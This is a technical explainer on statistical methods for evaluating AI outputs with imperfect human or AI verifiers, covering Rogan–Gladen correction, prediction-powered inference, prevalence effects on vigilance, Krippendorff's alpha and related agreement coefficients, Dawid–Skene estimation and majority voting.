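**Verifiers who barely discriminate.** The quantity a + r − 1, known as Youden's index, is close to zero when verifiers accept correct and faulty outputs at nearly the same rate. The correction divides by it, so small errors in p, a or r become large errors in θ. If n is the number of outputs under test, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known-correct and known-faulty items, the approximate variance of the estimate is

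**[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²r(1 − r)/m₀ ] / (a + r − 1)²**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the equivalent result for a random sample of outputs with known labels.

Corrected scores are imprecise when there are too few known items. With 300 outputs, 50 known-correct items, 50 known-faulty items and the acceptance rates in the table, the raw acceptance rate has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. After correction, the margin is about 16 points if r is 0.90 and 21 if r is 0.80. Testing 1,200 outputs instead of 300 would only reduce the 21 points to 19. The known-faulty items contribute more than half of the variance in this example, so the money would be better spent on planting more errors.

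Wrong reference labels can distort the corrected estimate. If 20% of the supposedly faulty items were in fact fine, verifiers with a true r of 0.90 and an a of 0.68 would reject 78% of the set, and the corrected estimate in the example would fall from 0.41 to 0.27. Mistakes on this scale are plausible, given that the EduPanel team discarded 8 of its 34 planted errors. Careful people also miss faults when they create reference labels. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently checked 80 conversations between an AI ordering assistant and simulated customers. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of the eight conversations on which they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect.

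In the same study, an automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch, so its measured defect rate was zero and correction had nothing to scale up. Human review of the batch confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero gives no information about how common defects are. That is true when r is unknown or close to zero, as it was for this gate. If r were reliably 0.50, then 100 acceptances in a row would make a fault rate above about 6% unlikely.

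### Prediction-powered alternatives

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct fallible verdicts, and it doesn't require separate estimates of a and r. Researchers obtain reliable labels for a random sample of the system's own outputs, subtract the verifiers' acceptance rate in that sample from the share that is actually correct, and add the difference to the acceptance rate for all outputs. If verifiers accept 66% of all outputs, but in the labelled sample they accept 65% when 79% are correct, the corrected estimate is 66 + 14 = 80%.

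A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the verdicts on the remaining outputs. The adjustment shrinks as the verdicts become less informative. If the verifiers are useless, the PPI++ estimate uses only the labelled sample, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes very unstable.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, even basic PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In its test on human preferences between chatbot answers, with a tenth of the data labelled, 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

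Its formulas give the approximate 95% margins below for the first section's verifiers, the careful A (a = 0.95, r = 0.90) and the careless B (a = 0.70, r = 0.50). The margins assume that the system is right 80% of the time and that researchers have verdicts on 1,000 outputs, plus both verdicts and reliable labels on another 100.

| Method | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample only, ignoring the verdicts | ±7.8 points | ±7.8 points |
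| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.2 | ±48 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 | ±11.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 | ±7.7 |

Verifier B's thousand verdicts are almost worthless. Using them in either of the untuned methods gives a worse estimate than throwing them away.

These results come from work on AI judges that treated human labels as the truth. The algebra applies equally to people, provided that the reference labels come from something more reliable than the people being tested, such as a panel of specialists with more time. The margins of error are less accurate for people because the formulas treat verdicts as independent, but one person's verdicts share that person's habits. The real uncertainty is therefore larger when a few people judge many items each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random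 resamples of the data. With human verifiers, researchers should resample the verifiers as well as the items. Testing an AI judge on a new set of known items also takes little effort, whereas each new human verifier has to spend time on them.

The prediction-powered methods can't use planted errors, because planted errors aren't a random sample of the system's output. As Fiedler explains, these methods need new labels for every system, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of known items as long as a and r stay the same across systems. If a or r differs, reusing the set can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, a model that was 5 points ahead appeared to be 33 points behind.

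PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a single system whose outputs experts can label reliably. Planted errors are more useful when labelling is very expensive, or when the researchers want to know r itself. A random sample of 100 outputs from a system that is right 95% of the time contains about five errors, far too few to measure r.

### How the share of errors changes vigilance

Adding known-faulty items makes errors more common, which can change how people check. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley studied people watching for brief signals, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites their work as evidence that observers are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that this also happens when people can look for as long as they like. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence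 effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. Their false alarm rate was also higher in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

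In signal detection terms, c fell from about 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists became more willing to report a cancer. Their d′ also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8, but 50 cases of each kind are too few to establish a change of that size. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result.

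The wider evidence indicates that rarity mainly affects caution. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more reluctant to report rare targets. The difference in c was 1.80 standard deviations, while d′ showed no consistent change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in c, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when participants were told after every answer whether they were right. In some categorization tasks without such feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and participants began to count borderline cases as targets.

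Most of this research concerns images, and checking an AI's text or code may work differently. Recchia and colleagues have some evidence from AI outputs. Partway through the medical dataset, they told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The clinician who judged every question then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and agreed with the official answers more often. The other clinicians showed no such change. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not be the only cause.

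Some organisations plant targets because doing so may keep people alert. Airport security systems project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with students looking for a letter T among Ls. Mixing 50 extra displays that all contained a T into 250 ordinary ones raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. With these added, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, and that it was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones.

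Other attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

This extra alertness is a source of measurement error. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its verifiers, like the radiologists in the clinic, accept 80% of correct outputs (a = 0.80) and reject 70% of incorrect ones (r = 0.70). They will accept 77.5% of all outputs. If researchers correct that figure with the rates from the laboratory session (a = 0.73, r = 0.88), they will estimate that the system is right 107% of the time.

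The EduPanel experts may have been unusually alert for the same reason. The researchers had altered 28% of the ratings the experts saw, while only 7% of the unaltered ratings were more than a point from the reference. The experts received no feedback on their answers, which may have limited the effect.

Researchers can avoid the problem by roughly matching the share of errors among the known items to the error rate they expect. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, they would add 50 known-faulty items and 200 known-correct ones. At an error rate of 5%, the same 50 faulty items would require 950 correct ones, more than most studies can include. Researchers can instead spread the planted errors over a longer period, as Evans and colleagues did, or accept a higher share of errors and measure r at two different shares to see how much it changes.

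## How is Krippendorff's alpha computed, and what does a value mean?

When several verifiers judge the same outputs, researchers can measure how consistent the verdicts are without knowing which outputs are correct. The simplest measure is the share of verdict pairs that match. However, two people who each accept 95% of outputs at random, without reading them, will match on 90.5% of outputs on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

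Krippendorff's alpha allows for such matches. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, and it compares the disagreement that researchers observe (Dₒ) with the disagreement they would expect by chance (Dₑ):

**α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ**

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same output. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts picked at random from the whole study, regardless of output. Alpha is 1 if verifiers always agree, 0 if their verdicts have no relation to the outputs, and negative if they disagree more than they would by chance. An alpha of 0.8 means that verifiers disagree one-fifth as much as they would by chance. It doesn't mean that they agree on 80% of outputs, or that 80% of their verdicts are right.

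In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 verdicts fall into one category, randomly paired verdicts would match about 56% of the time, so alpha is only 0.095.

### Three verifiers and ten outputs

Suppose three verifiers each accept or reject the same ten outputs. All three accept six outputs and reject one. Of the other three, two get a 2–1 vote to accept and one gets a 2–1 vote to reject. Each output has three pairs of verdicts, so there are 30 pairs in total. Two of the three pairs disagree on each split output, so 6 pairs disagree and 24 agree, which is 80% agreement.

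To calculate alpha, researchers put the verdicts into a coincidence matrix, which has a row and a column for each possible verdict:

1. For each output, list every pair of verdicts from different verifiers in both orders. Three verdicts give six ordered pairs.
2. Divide each pair by the number of verdicts on that output minus one, which here is 2. An output with three verdicts then adds 3 to the matrix, one for each verdict.
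3. Add up the results for all outputs.

An output that everyone accepts adds 3 to the accept–accept cell. A 2–1 vote to accept adds 1 to that cell and 1 to each of the two cells for disagreement. The ten outputs together give this matrix:

| | Accept | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Reject | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 7 | 30 |

The totals are the 23 acceptances and 7 rejections. The disagreements are off the diagonal, so Dₒ = 6/30 = 0.20. Dₑ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the 30, without replacement, differ, which is 2 × 23 × 7 / (30 × 29) = 0.370. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.370, or about 0.46.

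If the verifiers instead all accept four outputs and all reject three, with the same split votes on the other three, they still agree on 80% of pairs. But there are now 17 acceptances and 13 rejections, so Dₑ rises to 2 × 17 × 13 / (30 × 29) = 0.508, and alpha rises to about 0.61. Alpha is higher only because the verifiers all reject more of the outputs.

### Why alpha falls as a system improves

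The same thing happens when verifiers of constant skill check systems that err at different rates. Suppose all verifiers have the same correct-acceptance rate a and error-detection rate r, and that they make their mistakes independently. Over many outputs, alpha is then

**α = θ(1 − θ)(a + r − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]**

where θ is the true correctness rate and p the acceptance rate. The denominator is the total variation in the verdicts, and the numerator is the part that comes from verifiers treating correct and faulty outputs differently. If almost every output is correct, θ(1 − θ) is close to zero and mistakes make up most of the variation. The table applies the formula to three verifiers as careful as verifier A from the first section (a = 0.95, r = 0.90).

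| Outputs that are correct | Acceptance rate | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 88% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 78% | 89% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 91% | 90% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 0.13 |

Two systems can therefore have different alphas even if their verifiers are equally consistent. To compare the consistency of two groups of verifiers, researchers should give both groups the same outputs. They should also report the acceptance rate with any alpha, so that readers can judge how much of a low value is due to a shortage of errors.

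In the extreme case, three verifiers each judge 100 outputs, and together they accept 299 times and reject once. They agree on 99.3% of pairs of judgments, but alpha is exactly 0. If nobody rejects anything, the formula becomes 1 − 0/0, which Krippendorff defines as 0, so a perfect system checked by perfect verifiers would also score 0.

Critics call this a paradox. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, consider the low alpha justified. People can reach high agreement on very uneven data by choosing the common category without judging each item, so they think the test should be whether people agree on the rare category. They show that when rejections are rare, alpha is roughly the chance that a second verifier also rejects an output that the first has rejected. For the system that is right 95% of the time, that chance is 46%, and about half of all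 rejections are of correct outputs. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of an error in this system's output. The low alpha reflects this, even though the verifiers are as skilled as they were with the weaker systems.

### Graded verdicts and missing judgments

Many studies ask for grades, and a disagreement between 1 and 5 is more serious than one between 4 and 5. Alpha handles this with a distance function, which gives each pair of verdicts a weight. Dₒ is then the average weight over pairs on the same output, and Dₑ the average over random pairs. Krippendorff gives several such functions, of which three cover most evaluations:

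- **Nominal**, for unordered categories such as types of error. The weight is 0 if the verdicts match and 1 if they don't.
- **Interval**, for scores with equal steps. The weight is the squared difference, so 1 against 3 counts four times as much as 1 against 2.
- **Ordinal**, for grades that have an order but no fixed spacing. The distance is the number of verdicts from one grade to the other, with only half of those at the two end grades included, and the weight is its square.

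Suppose verifiers gave nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s and five 4s. The ordinal distance between two adjacent ratings is half their combined count, so it is (9 + 13)/2 = 11 between 1 and 2, and (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 between 3 and 4. After squaring, a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts less than half as much as one between 1 and 2 (about 56 against 121), because fewer verdicts were 3s or 4s.

The choice of distance function can change alpha a great deal. In Krippendorff's own example, four observers judge 12 items, and alpha is 0.743 with the nominal function, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people grade newspaper articles from 0 to 3 on how competitive an election challenger seemed. Alpha was 0.48 when they treated the grades as unordered and 0.76 when they treated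 them as ordered, because most disagreements were only one grade apart. Researchers should therefore choose the function from the meaning of the scale before they see the results. With accept-or-reject verdicts there is only one possible distance, so every function gives the same alpha.

Alpha also works when some verifiers skip some outputs. Step 2 of the calculation adjusts for the number of verdicts on each output, and an output with only one verdict drops out because there is no second verdict to compare. In Krippendorff's example, 7 of the 48 possible judgments are missing, and one more drops out because it is the only judgment on its item, which leaves 40.

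The calculation can't correct for the reason a judgment is missing. In the ten-output example, removing one verdict from an output that all three verifiers accepted lowers alpha only from 0.46 to 0.45, while removing the lone rejection from a 2–1 vote raises it to 0.59. Verifiers who skip the outputs they are unsure about can therefore make a study look more reliable than it is.

### How precise is a value?

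A different sample of outputs would give a different alpha. No exact formula describes how much alpha varies from sample to sample, so Hayes and Krippendorff estimate it with the bootstrap. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) sets out the procedure. A computer draws pairs of verdicts at random from the data, with repeats allowed, until it has as many pairs as the original study. It then calculates Dₒ for the new set and divides it by the original Dₑ, which varies less. After about 20,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

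In the newspaper study, which had 40 articles and 159 judgments, ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The same resamples give the probability that the true value is below a required minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. This probability is more useful than a test of whether alpha differs from zero, since verifiers can easily agree more than chance would predict and still be too inconsistent to rely on.

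Resampling pairs probably makes the interval too narrow, because pairs from the same output are linked. If three people accept or reject an output, a split vote always produces two disagreeing pairs. Resampling whole outputs avoids this problem. In the ten-output example, resampling pairs gives an interval from about 0 to 0.8, while resampling whole outputs gives one from about −0.1 to 1. Ten outputs are too few to learn much about the verifiers.

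ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page from the manual of a text-analysis program, gives minimum sample sizes for two coders and four equally common categories. Showing that alpha is at least 0.667 takes 81 codings, and showing that it is at least 0.800 takes 139. Rare categories require more codings: by the same formula, the 0.800 threshold would require about 560 if one category made up only 5% of the verdicts, as rejections might for a good system.

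### The thresholds of 0.800 and 0.667

Krippendorff's best-known advice is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800, and reject anything lower. Artstein and Poesio trace both cut-offs to his 1980 textbook, where he proposed the lower one very cautiously. By 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". ATLAS.ti repeats both cut-offs from the textbook's 2019 edition and advises stricter ones if a mistake could endanger someone's life.

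According to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Krippendorff's original reason for the 0.8 threshold was that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when reliability was lower. This argument assumes that the disagreement is random noise, which weakens correlations. If the disagreement follows a pattern, it can create correlations that aren't real, and Krippendorff advised analysts to look for such patterns.

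Other fields use different cut-offs. Many medical researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch, which calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. On that scale, the verifiers in the ten-output example improve from moderate to substantial even though they agree no more often than before. Both of their values are too low under Krippendorff's rule.

Reidsma and Carletta doubt that any single threshold can work. They simulated 3,000 items with known labels, added the kinds of mistakes a human coder might make, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They then tested it on the other 1,000 against both the faulty labels and the true ones. Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, so it was more accurate than its score on the faulty labels suggested. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network could learn to overuse it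 too, which inflated its score on the faulty labels. The level of agreement needed to prevent this depended on how strongly the input was related to the true labels. If the relationship was very strong, scores were inflated only when kappa, a measure similar to alpha, was below about 0.55. If it was weak, they could be inflated even when kappa was above 0.8.

The same objection applies to comparisons between AI systems. Suppose two verifiers each accept about half of the outputs and have an alpha of 0.800, so they disagree on about 10% of them. Their acceptance rates are the same if the disagreements go equally in both directions, but differ by 10 points if one verifier is always stricter. In that case, if each verifier checks a different system, a study that meets the threshold could easily rank the systems in the wrong order.

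Recent evaluations of AI outputs often fall short of 0.800. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three annotators scored 1,994 AI answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a reference answer, and the ordinal alpha was 0.79. Conditions were unusually good, since the annotators had relevant expertise, had passed a 350-task pilot and attended weekly evaluation sessions. Some answers also came from models that had not seen the source documents, which probably added many wrong answers and so helped to raise alpha.

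Without a reference answer, agreement can be much lower. In Zhang, Wang and Lei's ordering-assistant study, the two annotators agreed on whether there was a defect in 90% of conversations, but alpha calculated from the study's counts is only about 0.61. Alpha would probably be far lower for the three psychiatrists' five-point ratings of mental health replies, because one form of the intraclass correlation is equivalent to alpha for numerical scores.

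### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

The main alternatives to alpha all divide the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

**(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha define chance agreement differently. Kappa is for two verifiers, and its chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but they judged independently. Alpha calculates chance agreement from all the verdicts pooled together, regardless of who gave them.

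The difference matters when one verifier is much stricter. Suppose a lenient verifier accepts 90 of 100 outputs, and a strict one accepts 50 of those 90 and nothing else. They agree on 60% of the outputs. Verifiers with these acceptance rates would agree on 50% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. Alpha pools their verdicts, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 58%, so alpha is only 0.05.

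Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault in kappa, because it treats part of a systematic disagreement as chance. Artstein and Poesio reply that the two coefficients serve different purposes. They give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who seldom agree. Another pair might well give different advice, but when these two do agree, their advice is more credible than the same advice from two optimists. Kappa is thus suited to judging how far to trust the verdicts that two particular people share. In an evaluation, one usually wants to know whether other verifiers would reach the same verdicts, and alpha is suited to that.

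Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa are often close in practice. In the study by Han and colleagues, the average pairwise kappa was 0.801 and alpha was 0.79. With a strict cut-off of 0.800, the kappa would pass but the alpha would not.

Fleiss' kappa can be used with more than two verifiers. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it pools all the verdicts to estimate chance agreement, as alpha does. It is suitable if the categories are unordered and every output has the same number of verdicts, and for large samples it is almost identical to nominal alpha. In the ten-output example it is 0.44, slightly below alpha's 0.46, because alpha picks the second random verdict from the remaining 29, while Fleiss' kappa picks it from all 30.

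Feng and Zhao (2016) object in *Do Not Force Agreement* that this correction rewards small samples. However, they also cite a formula by the statistician Kilem Gwet which shows that the difference soon becomes negligible as the sample grows. It is only 0.02 with ten outputs and three verifiers, so it is a poor reason for choosing between the two.

### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over chance

Feng and Zhao mainly object that alpha's estimate of chance agreement has little to do with guessing. They argue that people guess more when a task is hard, so chance agreement should rise with difficulty. But in an experiment and a simulation they cite, alpha's estimate fell as the task became harder. They conclude that the estimate mainly measures how unevenly people use the categories.

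They defend an alternative, Gwet's AC1. For accept-or-reject verdicts, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p). This is the probability that two guessers agree, ½, multiplied by an estimate of how often verifiers guess, 4p(1 − p). That estimate is highest when verifiers accept half of the outputs and falls to zero when they accept or reject everything. The table shows the effect on the ten outputs.

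| | Six accepted by all, one rejected by all | Four accepted by all, three rejected by all |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

AC1 also depends on how often the system errs, but in the opposite direction. Its assumption about guessing is questionable too. If half of a system's outputs contained obvious errors, verifiers would accept about half without guessing, but AC1's estimate of the guessing rate would be at its maximum.

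AC1 has a more serious problem when errors are rare. In the earlier example of a system that is right 95% of the time, the careful verifiers, who catch nine errors in ten, agree on 90.1% of outputs and have an AC1 of 0.88. Three people who accept 95% of outputs at random, without reading them, agree on 90.5% and have an AC1 of 0.90. AC1 is therefore slightly higher for the random group than for the careful one. Alpha is 0.41 for the careful group and 0 for the random group.

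This supports Artstein and Poesio's defence of correcting for uneven categories. It doesn't support using 0.667 or 0.800 as a test of verifiers, since the careful group scores far below both. Feng and Zhao would also accept plain percentage agreement for easy tasks, where they found that it closely tracks AC1. In this case, though, the random group again scores higher than the careful group.

Alpha is the safer default for several verifiers, especially if some judgments are missing or the verdicts are graded. AC1 can be a useful second figure when errors are rare, provided that researchers have other evidence that the verifiers were paying attention, such as whether they caught a few planted errors.

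## Why use at least three verifiers, and what can their agreement not show?

Two verifiers are enough to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, but when they disagree about an output, researchers can't tell from the verdicts alone which of them is mistaken. A third verdict creates a majority, and over many outputs researchers can compare each verifier with the other two. A verifier who is often outvoted may be careless or unusually strict, but may also be the only one who notices the errors.

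### What a third verifier adds

Suppose verifiers C and D check the same 100 outputs. Both accept 70 and both reject 10. C alone accepts another 15, and D alone accepts another 5. The system is correct 85% of the time if C is always right, and 75% if D is. The verdicts fit both explanations exactly, along with many others in which C and D both make mistakes.

Checking more outputs would not resolve the ambiguity, because there are more unknowns than independent frequencies to estimate them from. Two verifiers can produce four patterns of verdicts: both accept, both reject, only C accepts, or only D accepts. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: the true correctness rate θ, and each verifier's correct-acceptance rate a and error-detection rate r.

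| Verifiers | Patterns of verdicts | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

With three verifiers the numbers match, provided that their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. This means that if one verifier wrongly rejects a correct output, the others are no more likely than usual to reject it too, and that the same holds for wrongly accepting faulty outputs. The covariance between the verdicts of verifiers 1 and 2, which measures how far their acceptances coincide beyond chance, is then

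**θ(1 − θ)(a₁ + r₁ − 1)(a₂ + r₂ − 1)**

With a third verifier, E, researchers can divide C's covariance with E by D's. θ and E's skill cancel out, so if C's covariance with E is twice D's, C's a + r − 1 is also twice D's. C and D alone have only one covariance, so researchers cannot make this comparison.

The same frequencies also fit a second solution, in which the correct and faulty outputs are swapped and every verifier is usually wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that most verifiers do better than chance. All three verifiers must also have some skill, because random verdicts carry no information about the other two verifiers. Three verifiers supply just enough frequencies to solve for the unknowns, so none are left to test whether the verifiers' errors are independent. Adding a fourth verifier leaves six frequencies for that test.

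### Estimating truth and skill together

The standard method for solving this problem comes from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their algorithm, which they call "slow but sure", alternates between two steps. In accept-or-reject terms, and following Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software, these are:

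1. Estimate the probability that each output is correct, using the verdicts, the overall share of correct outputs and the verifiers' current error rates.
2. Estimate each verifier's error rates again, using the probabilities from step 1 in place of the truth.

The calculation often starts from the majority verdicts and stops when the estimates no longer change.

The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily into verdicts on a system that is right 80% of the time:

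| | Rejects faulty outputs | Rejects correct outputs | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 75% | 40% | Reject |
| Verifier 2 | 65% | 30% | Reject |
| Verifier 3 | 90% | 20% | Accept |

If the output is faulty, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.049. If it is correct, the probability is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.096. Correct outputs are four times as common as faulty ones. The probability that this output is correct is therefore 89%, although two of the three verifiers rejected it.

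The model also uses information from biased verifiers. A verifier who rejects far too many outputs may seldom agree with colleagues, but an acceptance from that person is strong evidence that an output is correct. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to online workers' judgments about the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 judgments per sentence. It assigned most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, that certainty depends on how well the model's assumptions hold.

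The assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently is the one most likely to fail, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

Suppose that a system is right 80% of the time and that half of its errors are omissions that no verifier notices. The verifiers accept 95% of correct outputs and 95% of those with omissions, and they catch 90% of the other errors. The model will estimate that the system is right 90% of the time and that the verifiers catch 90% of its errors, when they actually reject fewer than half of the faulty outputs. Testing the verifiers on outputs with planted omissions would reveal the problem. Adding verifiers who also miss omissions would not, because the verdicts would still fit the model perfectly.

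### What a majority vote gains

Many studies skip the model and take the majority verdict. Three independent verifiers who are each right 80% of the time are all right on 51.2% of outputs (0.8³), and exactly two of them are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such verifiers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

When verifiers differ widely in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best verifier alone. If one verifier is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, the majority vote is right only 85% of the time.

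Shared mistakes reduce the gain even when the verifiers are equally skilled. In the table below, each of the three verifiers is still right 80% of the time, but all three misjudge a certain share of the outputs together and make their other mistakes independently.

| Outputs that all three misjudge together | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 88.6% |
| 10% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 84.2% |
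| 20% | 80.0% |

In the last row, every mistake is shared, so the majority is no better than a single verifier. Dorner and Hardt (2024) also note in *Don't Label Twice* that voting has no benefit in this extreme case. If everyone misjudges the same 10% of outputs, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many verifiers there are. Voting makes the result worse on outputs that each verifier is more likely to get wrong than right. If three verifiers each have a 40% chance of being right on a difficult output, their majority is right 35% of the time.

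The average of k verifiers whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent verifiers. In the 10% row of the table the correlation is 0.44, so the three verifiers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and ten would be equivalent to only 2.

Large panels of AI judges show a similar pattern. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 language models three sets of questions about what follows from a text. Based on their right and wrong answers, the 32 models were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. In panels of five or seven, the majority became slightly more accurate when one or two of the most accurate models were replaced with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. People may share fewer mistakes than AI models, but colleagues who learned the task from the same guidelines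 could share many. It therefore makes sense to recruit verifiers with different backgrounds, as long as each is competent.

### More outputs, or more verdicts on each?

Three verdicts per output cost three times as much as one. With a budget of 300 verdicts, verifiers could check 300 outputs once or 100 outputs three times. Suppose they are all as careful as verifier A from the first section (a = 0.95, r = 0.90) and the system is right 80% of the time. The acceptance rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points with 300 outputs and 7.2 with 100. Checking more outputs gives the smaller margin because the second and third verdicts on an output mostly repeat the first.

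Dorner and Hardt proved a related result about using human labels to compare two AI classifiers that sort items into two categories. If the budget is large enough, researchers are most likely to identify the better classifier by labeling as many items as possible, with one label per item. A numerical search over billions of combinations suggests this also holds for small budgets.

Taking the majority of three labels per item can make the average difference between the classifiers on each item at most 1.5 times as large. Labelling three times as many items makes the total difference stand out √3 (about 1.73) times as much from chance variation.

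Dorner and Hardt note that one label per item may not be best if the items themselves are expensive to obtain, or if labelling mistakes favour the worse classifier. Human verifiers' mistakes could do this when one system's errors are harder to notice, as they were for the persuasive models described in the first section.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* reaches the same conclusion from human ratings of documents. In this 2024 study, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

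Research from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seems to contradict this advice. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using five sets of human judgments on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They found that more than ten ratings per item often worked best. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five ratings per item are often insufficient.

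The apparent conflict arises because researchers want to answer different questions. When Pandita and colleagues compared models by how often they matched the majority view, one rating per item was usually best or close to it. For the toxicity data, detecting the difference between models required 2,500 ratings, with one per comment. When they instead compared how well the models reproduced the whole spread of opinion, 1,000 ratings were enough, but with 120 per comment, since a single rating can't show that 40% of people disagree with the majority. These results come from simulations, and no one has tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

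These simulations also treated every rating as coming from a different person. In practice one person rates many items, and a harsh rater affects all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the analysis while tracking who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated, the p-value for a difference in accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045 with the same number of ratings. Ignoring who gave each rating can therefore make a chance difference between systems look real.

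The number of people in a study therefore matters separately from the number of verdicts on each output. To compare how often two systems are correct, researchers can have most outputs checked once and divide the work among many verifiers who each see both systems. At least three verifiers should also check a shared subset, so that researchers can measure agreement and estimate skill. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that researchers seldom ask whether such a subset represents the rest of the data, a problem they can solve by choosing it at random.

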